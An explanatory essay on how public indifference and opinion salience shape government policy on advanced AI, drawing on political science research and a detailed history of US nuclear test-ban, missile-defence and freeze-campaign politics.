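# Public indifference, public opinion and government policy on advanced AI

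## What public indifference is and how it could affect policy

Public indifference means that people may hold an opinion about an issue but do not follow it, raise it with their representatives or base their vote on it. The public is indifferent to most of what governments do. Few voters would change their vote over a science agency's budget or the capital rules for banks, and officials mostly settle such matters among themselves and with the groups that have a direct stake in them. Political scientists disagree about how this affects policy. Some hold that governments neglect issues that voters ignore, while others think officials get more done, or do different things, when the public is not paying attention.

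Governments have funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) for about sixty years, and for most of that time the public took little notice. More recently, governments have also begun to fund AI safety, which includes research, testing and institutions intended to reduce harm from AI, and to regulate the companies that develop it. Research funding, safety funding and regulation have different supporters and opponents, and public inattention may affect each differently.

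People have clear views on regulating AI when asked. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of citizens in a range of political and economic settings, found strong support for regulation. Respondents generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. Yet few Americans name AI when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem, and governments do not seem to feel much pressure. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared the formal consultations on AI policy that the United States, Colombia and Australia held with their citizens, and concluded in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". It is unclear whether a large majority that pays little attention to AI can affect policy, and if so, how.

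### Opinion, salience and indifference

Public opinion means what people say they want in surveys, whether or not they otherwise think about the issue. Salience means how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Public indifference is low salience, so the public can favour regulating AI while being indifferent to the issue.

An invented example shows why the difference matters to a politician. A legislator represents 10,000 voters and won the last election by 500 votes. Seventy per cent of the voters want to keep the local hospital open, and seventy per cent want a law requiring AI developers to hold a licence. Over the hospital, 20 per cent of the 7,000 supporters would change their vote, as would 10 per cent of the 3,000 opponents, so a legislator who helps to close it loses 1,400 votes and gains 300. Over the licence, only 1 per cent of supporters would change their vote,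 against 3 per cent of opponents, some of whom work for companies that would need one. A legislator who opposes the licence would therefore lose 70 votes and gain 90. A survey would show the same majority on both issues, but a legislator who wanted to stay in office would follow only the majority on the hospital. These figures also leave out the money that the 90 opponents can give and the meetings they can ask for.

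Salience is harder to measure than opinion. The usual tool is the "most important problem" question, which Gallup has asked Americans since the 1940s. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that the answers mix how important an issue is to a voter with how big a problem it is. In his model, a voter judges a politician by adding up *b* × |*S* − *Q*| over all issues, where *b* is the importance the voter gives an issue, *S* is what the voter wants on it, and *Q* is the politician's position or the present policy. The distance between *S* and *Q* is the size of the problem. The voter's "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product, so the answer can change even if *b* does not. Using Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien showed that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose when Americans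 disliked Russia more.

A low score for AI could therefore mean that people don't care about it, that they care but are fairly content so far, or that they think inflation is a worse problem. If each person named only one problem, an issue that everyone ranked second would score zero.

### Four rival answers

Indifference may slow government action, as people who want stronger AI rules tend to assume. Legislators have limited time, and they spend it on issues where neglect could make them lose their seats. An issue that no voter raises is at a disadvantage in agenda-setting, the process that determines which issues get decision-makers' attention. A bill on such an issue may have majority support among the public and in the legislature and still never reach a vote.

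Indifference could equally let officials move faster. A minister who wants to fund a laboratory needs to persuade a finance ministry and perhaps a committee. If the public is watching, the minister must also deal with demonstrations, hostile questions and colleagues who fear for their seats. Fear of losing elections makes politicians act on popular demands, but it also makes them hesitate over anything that might prove unpopular, and public indifference removes that reason to hesitate.

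On another view, public indifference affects the aims of policy but has little effect on its speed. When an issue is technical and voters are not following it, officials defer to people who understand it, who often work for the laboratories or firms concerned. Lobbyists supply drafts and figures that nobody else has time to check. The result is redirection, a change in what policy aims at, where it applies or who benefits, rather than in its speed or size. A research budget might grow at the same rate under public scrutiny but fund different research.

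Finally, public indifference may not affect policy, because something else settles the decision whether or not the public is paying attention. War, a rival country's programme or a shortage of money could do this. Two opposed theories of democracy, both described in Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), also suggest that public attention matters little. Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue that decisive voters determine economic policy and that business is weak. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that concentrated wealth gives business the upper hand in government. Under either theory, the same side would usually prevail however much attention the public paid.

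Public indifference could affect different policies in different ways at the same time. It could make research funding easier to secure while stalling rules for developers, and an average over both would hide the two effects.

### How closely policy follows opinion

The classic evidence comes from Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, who set changes in Americans' preferences between 1935 and 1979 beside changes in policy. The two moved in the same direction to a considerable extent, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue salient. Their evidence also suggested that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against concluding that such responsiveness pervades American politics. (Responsiveness is the degree to which policy moves in the direction public opinion moves.)

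The study's design limits what it can show about indifference in two ways. According to Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, the study measured salience by the share of people able to answer the question, so fewer "don't knows" meant a more salient issue. By that measure, an issue would count as salient if everybody had a ready answer but nobody based their vote on it, and AI regulation may be close to that. The method also works only when opinion changes, and opinion seldom changes much. In a larger collection of 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, 58 per cent showed no shift of six percentage points or more. The comparison would therefore miss a steady majority that waits for years without getting the law it wants.

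Twenty years later Paul Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, coded the results of studies from major journals and literature reviews. He concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that salience strengthens this effect, and that the effect remains strong after allowing for the activities of interest groups, parties and elites. He also found that responsiveness had not changed significantly over time, but judged that one could generalise from these studies only to a limited extent. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that policy in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom was more likely to respond to opinion in the areas people cared about more.

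Burstein's caution about generalising matters because researchers usually start from questions that pollsters have asked, and pollsters mostly ask about what is already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* instead started from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them as a whole. The two results are consistent if opinion affects policy on visible issues and these are a small part of what government decides. That reading favours the view that indifference weakens the link between majority wishes and policy, but leaves open how policy would then change.

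Martin Gilens (2012) found in *Affluence and Influence* that government policy was strongly associated with the preferences of high-income Americans. Its association with the preferences of low- and middle-income Americans was weak and not statistically significant. Some of the apparent influence of majorities may therefore come from cases in which they and the affluent wanted the same policies.

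### Whose attention politicians follow

None of these studies can show who moved first from week to week, because surveys are too infrequent. In *Who Leads?*, Pablo Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) used Twitter data instead. They collected 651,116 messages that members of the US Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with messages from four groups of citizens in the same period. About 25,000 randomly chosen US users represented the general public. Ten thousand users who followed at least one of five large news outlets represented the attentive public, the minority who follow politics between crises. The last two groups, of 10,000 users each, represented the two parties' supporters. Each user in these groups followed three or more members of Congress from one party and none from the other.

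The team used a computer model to sort the words of the messages into topics, and kept 46 political issues, from gun violence to the Ebola outbreak. They then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each group's attention to an issue on a given day from the attention that all the groups and 36 news outlets gave it over the previous seven days. To present the results, they supposed that one group went from giving an issue none of its attention to giving it ten per cent, and used the model to predict the total attention the others would give the issue in response over fifteen days.

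| Group whose attention rises by ten points | Response of Democrats in Congress, one-day rise | Response of Democrats in Congress, lasting rise | Response of Republicans in Congress, one-day rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's supporters | about 3 points | 7 points | about 3 points |
| Attentive public | 2.25 points | 5.75 points | about 1.75 points |
| General public | 2 points | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |

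Legislators also influenced their supporters, but more weakly. When attention in Congress rose by the same amount, attention among Republican supporters rose by only 0.75 to 1.25 points. Barberá and colleagues concluded that legislators follow more than they lead, that they follow their own supporters most, and that there is little evidence they follow the general public.

The table suggests a slightly different emphasis, since the general public's figures are not far below those of the attentive public. The general public differs in giving politics so little attention that a ten-point shift hardly ever happens. Legislators were also somewhat more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, than in 2013. Supporters had a further advantage because legislators followed them most closely on the issues they cared about most, but did not follow the general public any more closely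 on its favourite issues.

These data are tweets, however, and a member of Congress can post about an issue for two years without ever voting on it. *Who Leads?* also acknowledges that its method cannot exclude an unobserved cause that moved everyone at once. Schiff later examined the same kind of question for Congress and AI. *Who Leads?* does establish that "the public" is too coarse a term. If a few thousand committed partisans took up AI, Congress might start talking about it while the country at large remained indifferent.

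### What an organised minority can change

US medical research provides better evidence on how advocacy affects funding. In the 1980s people with AIDS, and after them people with breast cancer, organised to demand research on their diseases, and people with other diseases copied them. The number of large non-profit groups working on disease advocacy grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003 (Thomas 2012, *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*). In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, Rachel Kahn Best (2012) followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, comparing federal research money for each disease with the tax records of advocacy groups, their testimony in Congress and the number of deaths.

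Diseases with strong advocates received millions of dollars more than those without. On average, each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research support the next year, according to the journalist Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013). The figure comes with a warning that nobody can separate cause from effect. For example, a disease whose science is advancing may attract both lobbyists and grants.

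Officials had earlier thought of research funds as going to the scientists with the best proposals, for everyone's benefit. As advocacy spread, they came to think of patients with particular diseases as the recipients, which raised the question of who deserved the money. Funding for lung and liver cancer, which people associate with smoking and drinking, grew far less than the death toll would suggest. Pancreatic cancer did badly because its patients often die before they can campaign. Advocates also introduced a way to compare funding across diseases. In 1984 the breast cancer campaigner Rose Kushner pointed out that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient (Los Angeles Times, *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds*, 2012). Such comparisons were later made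 in "dollars per death", and Congress pressed the NIH to respect them. Over the years funding did come to track mortality more closely, against the wishes of NIH officials who wanted to use scientific criteria.

Advocacy for one disease may take money from others. The Los Angeles Times described a contest over a fixed budget in which sickle cell anaemia and cervical cancer lost ground, and Hughes (2013), in *The disease olympics*, saw the same danger as research budgets shrank. Best's dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, also found that money shifted away from diseases that mainly affect women and racial minorities. But it found that the gains from advocacy spilled over from one disease to others, because more constituencies meant more support for a larger total budget. The NIH budget was growing fast in those years, and the spillover may not continue when budgets are tight.

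How far lobbying distorted the science is also open to dispute. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of groups for rare diseases, found that lobbying was associated with "soft earmarks", in which Congress asks the NIH to pay attention to a named disease. But these requests were associated only with special types of grant that make up less than a third of the total. Lobbying was also more likely to be associated with a change in funding where the scientific opportunity was greater, so some of it may have given officials useful information.

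Best's case supports the redirection answer. Patients and their families changed the aims of policy, and scientists, who had been the insiders, lost control. Most Americans had no view on how the NIH budget was divided, before or after the change. When most people are indifferent, a small group that cares can redirect policy, and that group need not be an industry.

### Quiet politics

Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks industry fills that space more often. In a 2011 book on the control of companies in Europe and Japan, he developed the idea of "quiet politics", in which officials and organised interests make decisions while voters are not watching. When voters pay little attention to an issue, governments defer to experts, and firms have much of the expertise on takeover and banking rules. Governments hand the question to a committee of experts, many of them managers or people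 appointed by firms, which biases the process towards business. Nobody challenges this bias unless companies disagree among themselves. Business also benefits from its leaders' place in elite networks and from associations that represent a whole sector.

Culpepper thinks organised interests can lose. Voters influence a government only when it believes they are paying attention, and they pay attention through the media. He therefore sees the media as central to how democracy corrects itself. No single company or ministry controls all the media, and reporters want a story even when a large corporation owns their newspaper. A group with little money can beat a rich one if it gets the issue covered and makes people care, because publicity moves the decision out of the committee room and makes the number of people on each side matter.

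In Switzerland, where citizens vote directly on many proposals, business has both lost and won on issues salient enough that the public decided them. A united business community lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. It won the vote on a proposed inheritance tax by persuading the public. Business associations described the tax as a killer of small and medium-sized companies, the press adopted the phrase, and opinion turned against the proposal.

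Some bargains between government and business also survive intense public attention. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept accommodating German car makers, on whom the country's growth depended. Groups other than business also use quiet politics. Danish trade unions, for example, have used the same private channels.

Two changes since 2011 worry Culpepper. Individual companies, above all the technology giants, have become more important political actors than business associations, and some control how people get information. Audiences have also split, so different outlets carry different stories. Coverage that reaches only part of the electorate puts less pressure on a government than coverage everyone sees.

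Culpepper's article is a commentary on case studies, mainly European, which cannot show how often quiet politics prevails. It also seems to conflict with Burstein, who found that the effect of public opinion remained after accounting for organised groups. They conflict less if Burstein's sources dealt mostly with issues visible enough for pollsters to ask about, because Culpepper expects organised interests to prevail on less visible issues.

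### When politicians make the opinion they follow

Changes in public opinion may begin with politicians rather than the public. In Wikisum's version of this objection to Page and Shapiro, a president who wants a law may first campaign for it, public opinion then moves, and the law follows. Judging by the dates, opinion would appear to have led policy, even though the plan for the policy had led opinion. Page and Shapiro checked whether enacted policy came before changes in opinion, but did not deal adequately with campaigning before enactment.

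They later supplied some of the evidence for this. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that the content of network television news accounted for a high proportion of the changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators had a very strong effect, and experts and popular presidents also moved opinion their way. Unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from their own positions. A politician can also move voters without any argument. Kuipers, in *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, distinguishes voters who find their legislator's reasons persuasive from those who just adopt the legislator's position.

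The objection does not defeat the case for responsiveness, since Barberá and colleagues found that citizens and Congress influence each other and that citizens have the larger effect. But the study measured what people talk about, and legislators may take up a subject because the public is discussing it and then influence which side the public takes. The risk is probably greatest where people care least. Someone who has never thought about licences for AI developers has little basis for questioning a confident speaker, and a majority in a survey may partly reflect the views people heard first.

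### What it takes to judge a case

To show that indifference affected a particular decision, one needs evidence of both public attention and public preference. Evidence of attention should come from more than one source, such as newspaper coverage, letters to legislators and the share of people who answer "don't know", because the "most important problem" question has flaws. Evidence of preference should show what people wanted, how firmly they wanted it, and whether the majority held when the question mentioned a drawback. Without evidence of preference, the government may have failed to act because few people wanted it to.

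Laws and budgets take a long time to prepare, which can make it hard to tell whether public opinion influenced them. If a government signs a law a month after a wave of public alarm, the alarm may look like the cause even if officials drafted the text two years earlier. The relevant date is when the people in charge committed to the policy, which is often recorded in a memorandum or budget request that few people saw at the time.

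The hardest part of showing that public opinion changed a policy is ruling out other causes. A focusing event, which is a sudden event such as an accident or a product launch that draws wide attention to an issue, reaches officials as well as voters. A minister who reads about a reactor accident may tighten the rules because they fear another accident rather than because they fear losing the next election, and the public record will look much the same either way. Foreign competition and lobbying can also rise at the same time as public concern.

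The most useful cases are therefore those in which attention changed while preferences stayed roughly the same. If indifference slows governments, they should act faster as people start paying attention. If it lets them act more freely, projects that had passed easily should face delays. If it lets insiders set policy aims, budgets may keep growing and laws may keep passing, but different people should benefit. If it has no effect, policy should stay the same or change only in response to something else, such as a rival country's weapons programme.

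## Nuclear weapons: the test ban, the years of apathy and the freeze campaign

Many Americans began to worry about nuclear weapons in the 1950s, mostly stopped after 1963 and started again around 1980. Their views on what the government should do changed much less. Presidents tested, built and negotiated over nuclear weapons throughout, so one can compare their actions in periods of high and low public attention. The comparison is rough because relations with the Soviet Union, the war in Vietnam and the weapons themselves were also changing.

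### Fallout and the campaign against testing

At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected eight megatons and got fifteen, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, reached a Japanese fishing boat called the Lucky Dragon and contributed to the death of one of its crew. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's collection of declassified US documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

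Fallout reached American homes as well. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 radioactive strontium-90 began appearing in wheat and milk, as Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). The chemist Linus Pauling and other scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of the weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies cast doubt on this.

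The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), announced itself in 1957 with a large advertisement in the New York Times. Another showed Benjamin Spock, the country's favourite baby doctor, frowning over a small girl. In May 1960 thousands of people came to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had both suspended nuclear testing, and in late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue.

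Much of that support probably depended on the Soviets having stopped too. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a dissertation on public opinion and arms control, compares the different questions pollsters asked about testing. When they asked in 1955 and 1956 whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, about 80 per cent said no and 15 per cent said yes. Interviewers then asked those who had said no about an agreement under which all countries, including Russia, would stop. Sixty-two per cent of them approved, or about 50 per cent of the whole sample. With the 15 per cent who would have stopped anyway, that makes 65 per cent for a mutual ban. Only 27 per cent wanted to go on testing regardless.

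This pattern was fairly stable. In surveys from 1946 to 1963, support for continued US testing averaged 60 per cent, while support for a ban that bound both countries averaged 67 per cent. A politician who saw the answers to only one of these questions could badly misread the voters, as Adlai Stevenson seems to have done. As the Democratic presidential candidate in 1956, he called for an end to large H-bomb tests without making clear that the Soviets would have to stop as well. President Dwight Eisenhower attacked the idea as a one-sided concession, and most political reporters concluded that the proposal had lost Stevenson votes.

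Americans worried a great deal about nuclear war but rather little about testing, the policy SANE wanted to change. In 1959, according to Boyer, 64 per cent called war, especially nuclear war, the nation's most urgent problem. When pollsters asked open-ended questions about the most important problem or election issue, between 1 and 5 per cent named testing. When they offered a list of issues or asked about testing directly, interest averaged 34 per cent. Only 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban, and in November 1961, 61 per cent thought the air did not yet contain enough radiation to be dangerous.

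### From the moratorium to the treaty

Eisenhower and his advisers discussed public opinion in private, which is better evidence of its influence than their speeches. In May 1954 he complained to the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he was reluctant to overrule the AEC, and he did little for four years. According to *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, a 2003 History News Network essay, he ordered a study of a test ban in September 1956, during the campaign against Stevenson, and mentioned people's rising concern about radiation. The next year he told weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

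In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington in an awkward position. The following month, according to a record in Burr and Montford's collection, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a panel of advisers he feared that the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies without some move towards arms control. He asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation". In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same.

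Most of these remarks concern opinion abroad. Dulles did once say that the government risked losing the support of many of its own people, but fear of losing Japan is not a response to American voters. The halt also required little military sacrifice. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had reported in March that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon.

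The three governments then negotiated for almost five years without agreeing on a complete ban. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance but could not easily tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so US negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. The negotiators first asked for twenty visits a year, then came down to eight or ten, and John F. Kennedy, president from 1961, was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

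The Soviets resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later but put off atmospheric tests until spring 1962, a delay that History News Network attributes to renewed protest. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Graham found little sign that the crisis changed what Americans thought about testing, although it made them more afraid of war. It had more effect on the two leaders, who exchanged private messages about a ban, some of them through Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University. On 2 July Khrushchev reversed his position and accepted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States had offered versions of this treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

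Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. He was quarrelling with China, whose delegates arrived in Moscow for talks three days after his announcement, and a treaty would isolate China if it insisted on testing a bomb. He also worried that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. According to an essay of May 1970 in The New York Review of Books, he badly needed to spend less on arms and more on his people's standard of living. Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and said in March 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

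Two American officials later gave protest much of the credit for the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC at the time, attributed it to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited SANE, Pauling and Women Strike for Peace. Their opinions carry some weight because neither man was an outside campaigner with a reputation to protect. However, both statements come from the History News Network essay, which encourages peace activists to try again and reports Wiesner's view second-hand. The New York Review of Books essay expresses doubt that public opinion alone could have produced the treaty, and points to Cuba and Khrushchev's difficulties.

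The timing supports those who doubt that protest produced the test ban. Protest had been strong since 1957, yet for most of that time governments made no progress towards a treaty. They reached agreement in 1963 because Khrushchev accepted an offer he had previously rejected. But without the protests there might have been no moratorium and no offer to accept. Public pressure may also help explain why the treaty banned only the tests that scattered fallout, though the dispute over inspectors would have led negotiators to the same result.

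Public opinion probably mattered more in the Senate, where the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. Kennedy told aides that getting it through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to the thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*. Graham counted 23 senators who regularly voted against Kennedy on related issues, so about a dozen more could have defeated the treaty. Once polls showed very large majorities for it, Kennedy's opponents saw little to gain from a fight, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

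Kennedy also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose opposition would have defeated the treaty. They demanded an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere and better monitoring of the Soviets. Kennedy agreed to all four. Few people celebrating the treaty paid attention to these terms.

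### The years of apathy

Attention fell almost at once. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had dropped from 64 per cent to 16 per cent. Boyer took the two figures from different collections of polls, so the questions may have differed, but later surveys also suggest that concern had fallen. In 1969 Gallup asked for the two or three most important problems, and 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam while 2 per cent mentioned nuclear war.

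Boyer considered two popular explanations for public apathy and found them incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had argued that people numb themselves to a threat too large to bear, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both might explain why people ignore nuclear weapons in general, but not why Americans worried about them in 1960 and had stopped by 1970, since the threat and the contractors existed in both years.

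He thought instead that the treaty had made people feel safer, and that they were partly right, because relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Testing had also moved underground, where there was nothing for television to film, and the government talked less about fallout shelters. Meanwhile Seaborg was promising cheap nuclear power and medical wonders, and these hopeful images of the atom displaced the frightening ones. Strategy had become a subject for specialists at research institutes, who assured the public that each side's ability to destroy the other would prevent a war. Most of the remaining activists then turned their attention to Vietnam. In July 1966 SANE's board put disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

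The Vietnam War cannot have started the decline. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that the public had turned to other things, more than a year before the war's major escalation. Boyer adds that the student radicals of the New Left had by then broken with SANE, which they found stuffy and autocratic, and that they trusted Washington's managers to avoid a nuclear war. The treaty fits the timing better than Vietnam does. In this case a change in policy seems to have changed public attention, which is the reverse of what campaigners usually hope for.

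The weapons programmes continued after the treaty. The United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, and it learned to conduct underground most of the kinds of tests it had conducted in the atmosphere. When the New York Review of Books asked for figures in April 1970, the AEC reported 98 announced US tests before the treaty and 210 after it. That comparison exaggerates the increase because the pre-treaty count is too low. The AEC's pre-treaty counts for the United States and the Soviet Union total 224, but Burr and Montford's figures imply well over 400 for 1953 to 1958 and 1961 to 1962 alone. Still, nobody disputes that testing continued at a high rate.

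Much of the build-up began while people were frightened, so public indifference can't fully explain it. Fear of war can increase support for weapons as well as for disarmament. In August 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the United States had more than 500 missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966. President Kennedy's administration had set that target in the autumn of 1961, a few months after he urged Americans on television to prepare for a nuclear attack.

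Apathy may have helped to keep underground testing legal. The political scientist Roy Licklider wrote in 1971 that the shift of attention to Vietnam had removed much of the public pressure on the government to change its nuclear policies. Yet attempts to ban all testing had also failed during the years of protest, when that pressure was strongest.

Governments also signed more nuclear arms agreements during the years of apathy than during the years of protest, so public indifference did not simply stall action. They agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space and off the ocean floor. A group of Latin American states renounced nuclear weapons in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to limits on missile defences and a five-year limit on the number of long-range missiles.

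Critics at the time called these agreements cosmetic. SALT I put no limit on the number of warheads a missile could carry, just as the United States was starting to fit more of them. A researcher in Stockholm observed that neither side had given up any weapons system except to replace it with a newer one. This is roughly what one would expect if officials were free to follow their own aims. They wanted stable relations with Moscow and better weapons, and with few voters watching they could have both. But the 1963 treaty had followed the same pattern when the public was paying much closer attention, so indifference cannot be the whole explanation.

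### Missile defence comes to the suburbs

In June 1967 Wiesner, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remarked that the public seemed to care little either way about anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. That September the government announced an anti-ballistic missile system called Sentinel. The Army wanted to put some of the missiles near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and residents of nearby suburbs objected to having nuclear warheads near their homes. Local scientists came to their meetings and explained what could go wrong. Plans to build nearby moved people to act, which nuclear strategy had never done, and plans for data centres have since had the same effect.

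Richard Nixon's new administration suspended work on Sentinel in early 1969. In March it announced a revised system, Safeguard, which would protect missile bases in thinly populated areas instead of cities. Nixon argued that no defence could save the cities from a large Soviet attack, and that trying to build one might look like preparation for a first strike. McNamara had made much the same argument in 1967, so the protests explain the timing of the change better than the strategic argument does, though the change of president may also have contributed.

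The protesters got the missiles moved but did not stop the programme. The Senate narrowly approved Safeguard in August 1969. Three years later, SALT I limited each country to two such systems.

Graham found that, nationally, more people supported missile defence than opposed it throughout the dispute, although supporters were not a majority. The only group that changed its mind was a politically active elite, less than a tenth of the public. It had been more favourable than everyone else before the congressional hearings of 1969 and turned strongly against deployment after them. Limited local activity and extensive television coverage led many members of Congress to think the public was hostile. If Graham is right, they were responding to an opposition that most voters did not share, and officials who rarely hear from the public can easily mistake the views of the people they do hear from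 for public opinion.

### The freeze campaign

Boyer dated the first signs of renewed concern to the late 1970s. Several alarming events came close together, including the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. The invasion ended any chance that the Senate would approve the SALT II treaty. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising a large military build-up, and some of his officials talked about surviving a nuclear war.

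In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her "freeze" was easy to explain. Unlike Stevenson's proposal in 1956, it clearly bound both sides, which most Americans had said they wanted since 1955. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated for it in New York, and that autumn voters in California and several other states approved freeze proposals.

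Congress gave the campaign a partial victory. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed one by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. The resolution had no legal force, which let many members please the campaigners without giving up a weapon. Later the same month the House voted money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and that autumn the Senate rejected the freeze. Congress later halved the number of MX missiles Reagan wanted, though partly because nobody could agree on a safe place to put them.

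Reagan's conduct is harder to interpret. He opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, adopted a friendlier tone towards Moscow in January 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles. History News Network includes him among politicians who talked lightly of using nuclear weapons and then quickly reversed themselves. In Graham's account, the movement grew suddenly when Reagan took arms control off the agenda and declined when he put it back. This would mean that the campaign lost its purpose once it had secured the talks.

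The dates only loosely fit the idea that the campaign led to arms control. The talks opened in the same month as the New York demonstration, and the campaign had its greatest success in Congress almost a year later. European allies were also pressing for negotiations because they faced their own protests over new American missiles. The 1987 treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and changed Soviet policy. Reagan never accepted the freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The campaign probably made it harder for Reagan to avoid talks, but there is little evidence that it determined what he agreed to.

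### How large a majority it takes

Graham tried to work out how much public support it takes to change policy. He compared more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions on four initiatives: the failed 1940s plan for international control of atomic energy, the test ban, SALT I with its limits on missile defence, and SALT II. For each, he asked whether public opinion had helped put the issue on the agenda and then affected negotiation, ratification and implementation. He also read officials' papers to see whether they knew the poll results. He used his findings to draw up a scale of public support.

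| Public support | Effect on policy, according to Graham | His example from the test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decisions | None |
| 50–59% | A popular president can ignore it, but gives opponents an opening | Eisenhower and Kennedy kept to the moratorium although a majority favoured testing |
| 60–69% | Prevails even against powerful agencies | Eisenhower negotiated for a ban against the advice of his military and atomic energy advisers |
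| 70–79% | The government acts and opponents are afraid to object | The Senate ratified the treaty |
| 80% or more | Sweeps all opposition aside | Kennedy resumed testing after the Soviets did |

The scale does not include salience. If it is correct, a large enough majority can constrain a government even on a subject that only one voter in twenty names unprompted. That would be a serious objection to the idea that politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect how anyone votes. The test ban is an imperfect example, though, because many of the people who never mentioned testing were worried about nuclear war.

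Four initiatives are also very few for a scale with five steps, and all four concern one country and one kind of policy. Graham called the categories heuristic, and set the threshold for consensus at about two-thirds because the Senate needs that share to ratify a treaty. He then illustrated the effects with the same cases he had inferred them from. Thresholds of 55 and 75 per cent could probably have explained so few decisions just as convincingly.

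It is also hard to decide which poll to use. In 1955 the same sample, in the same interviews, was 80 per cent against stopping the tests and 65 per cent in favour of a mutual ban. Graham's example of near-unanimity, 89 per cent in favour of resuming tests in September 1961, comes from a poll in Minnesota. He also treats the moratorium as unpopular, whereas Boyer reports 77 per cent support for it in late 1959. Nelson Rockefeller, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, called for new underground tests, and former President Harry Truman backed him, even though 77 per cent support should have kept opponents quiet. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the moratorium formally over, although he did not resume testing.

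The complete test ban is another case in which policy did not follow public opinion. Average support for a mutual ban was above 60 per cent, but no such treaty followed. Graham argues that Kennedy did not know how popular it was. Neither his pollster nor his staff had noticed that people who favoured testing also favoured a mutual ban, and he learned it from the reactions of crowds after he had settled for the limited treaty. Several advisers believed that he regretted the choice. But Khrushchev would have refused the inspections regardless of American public opinion.

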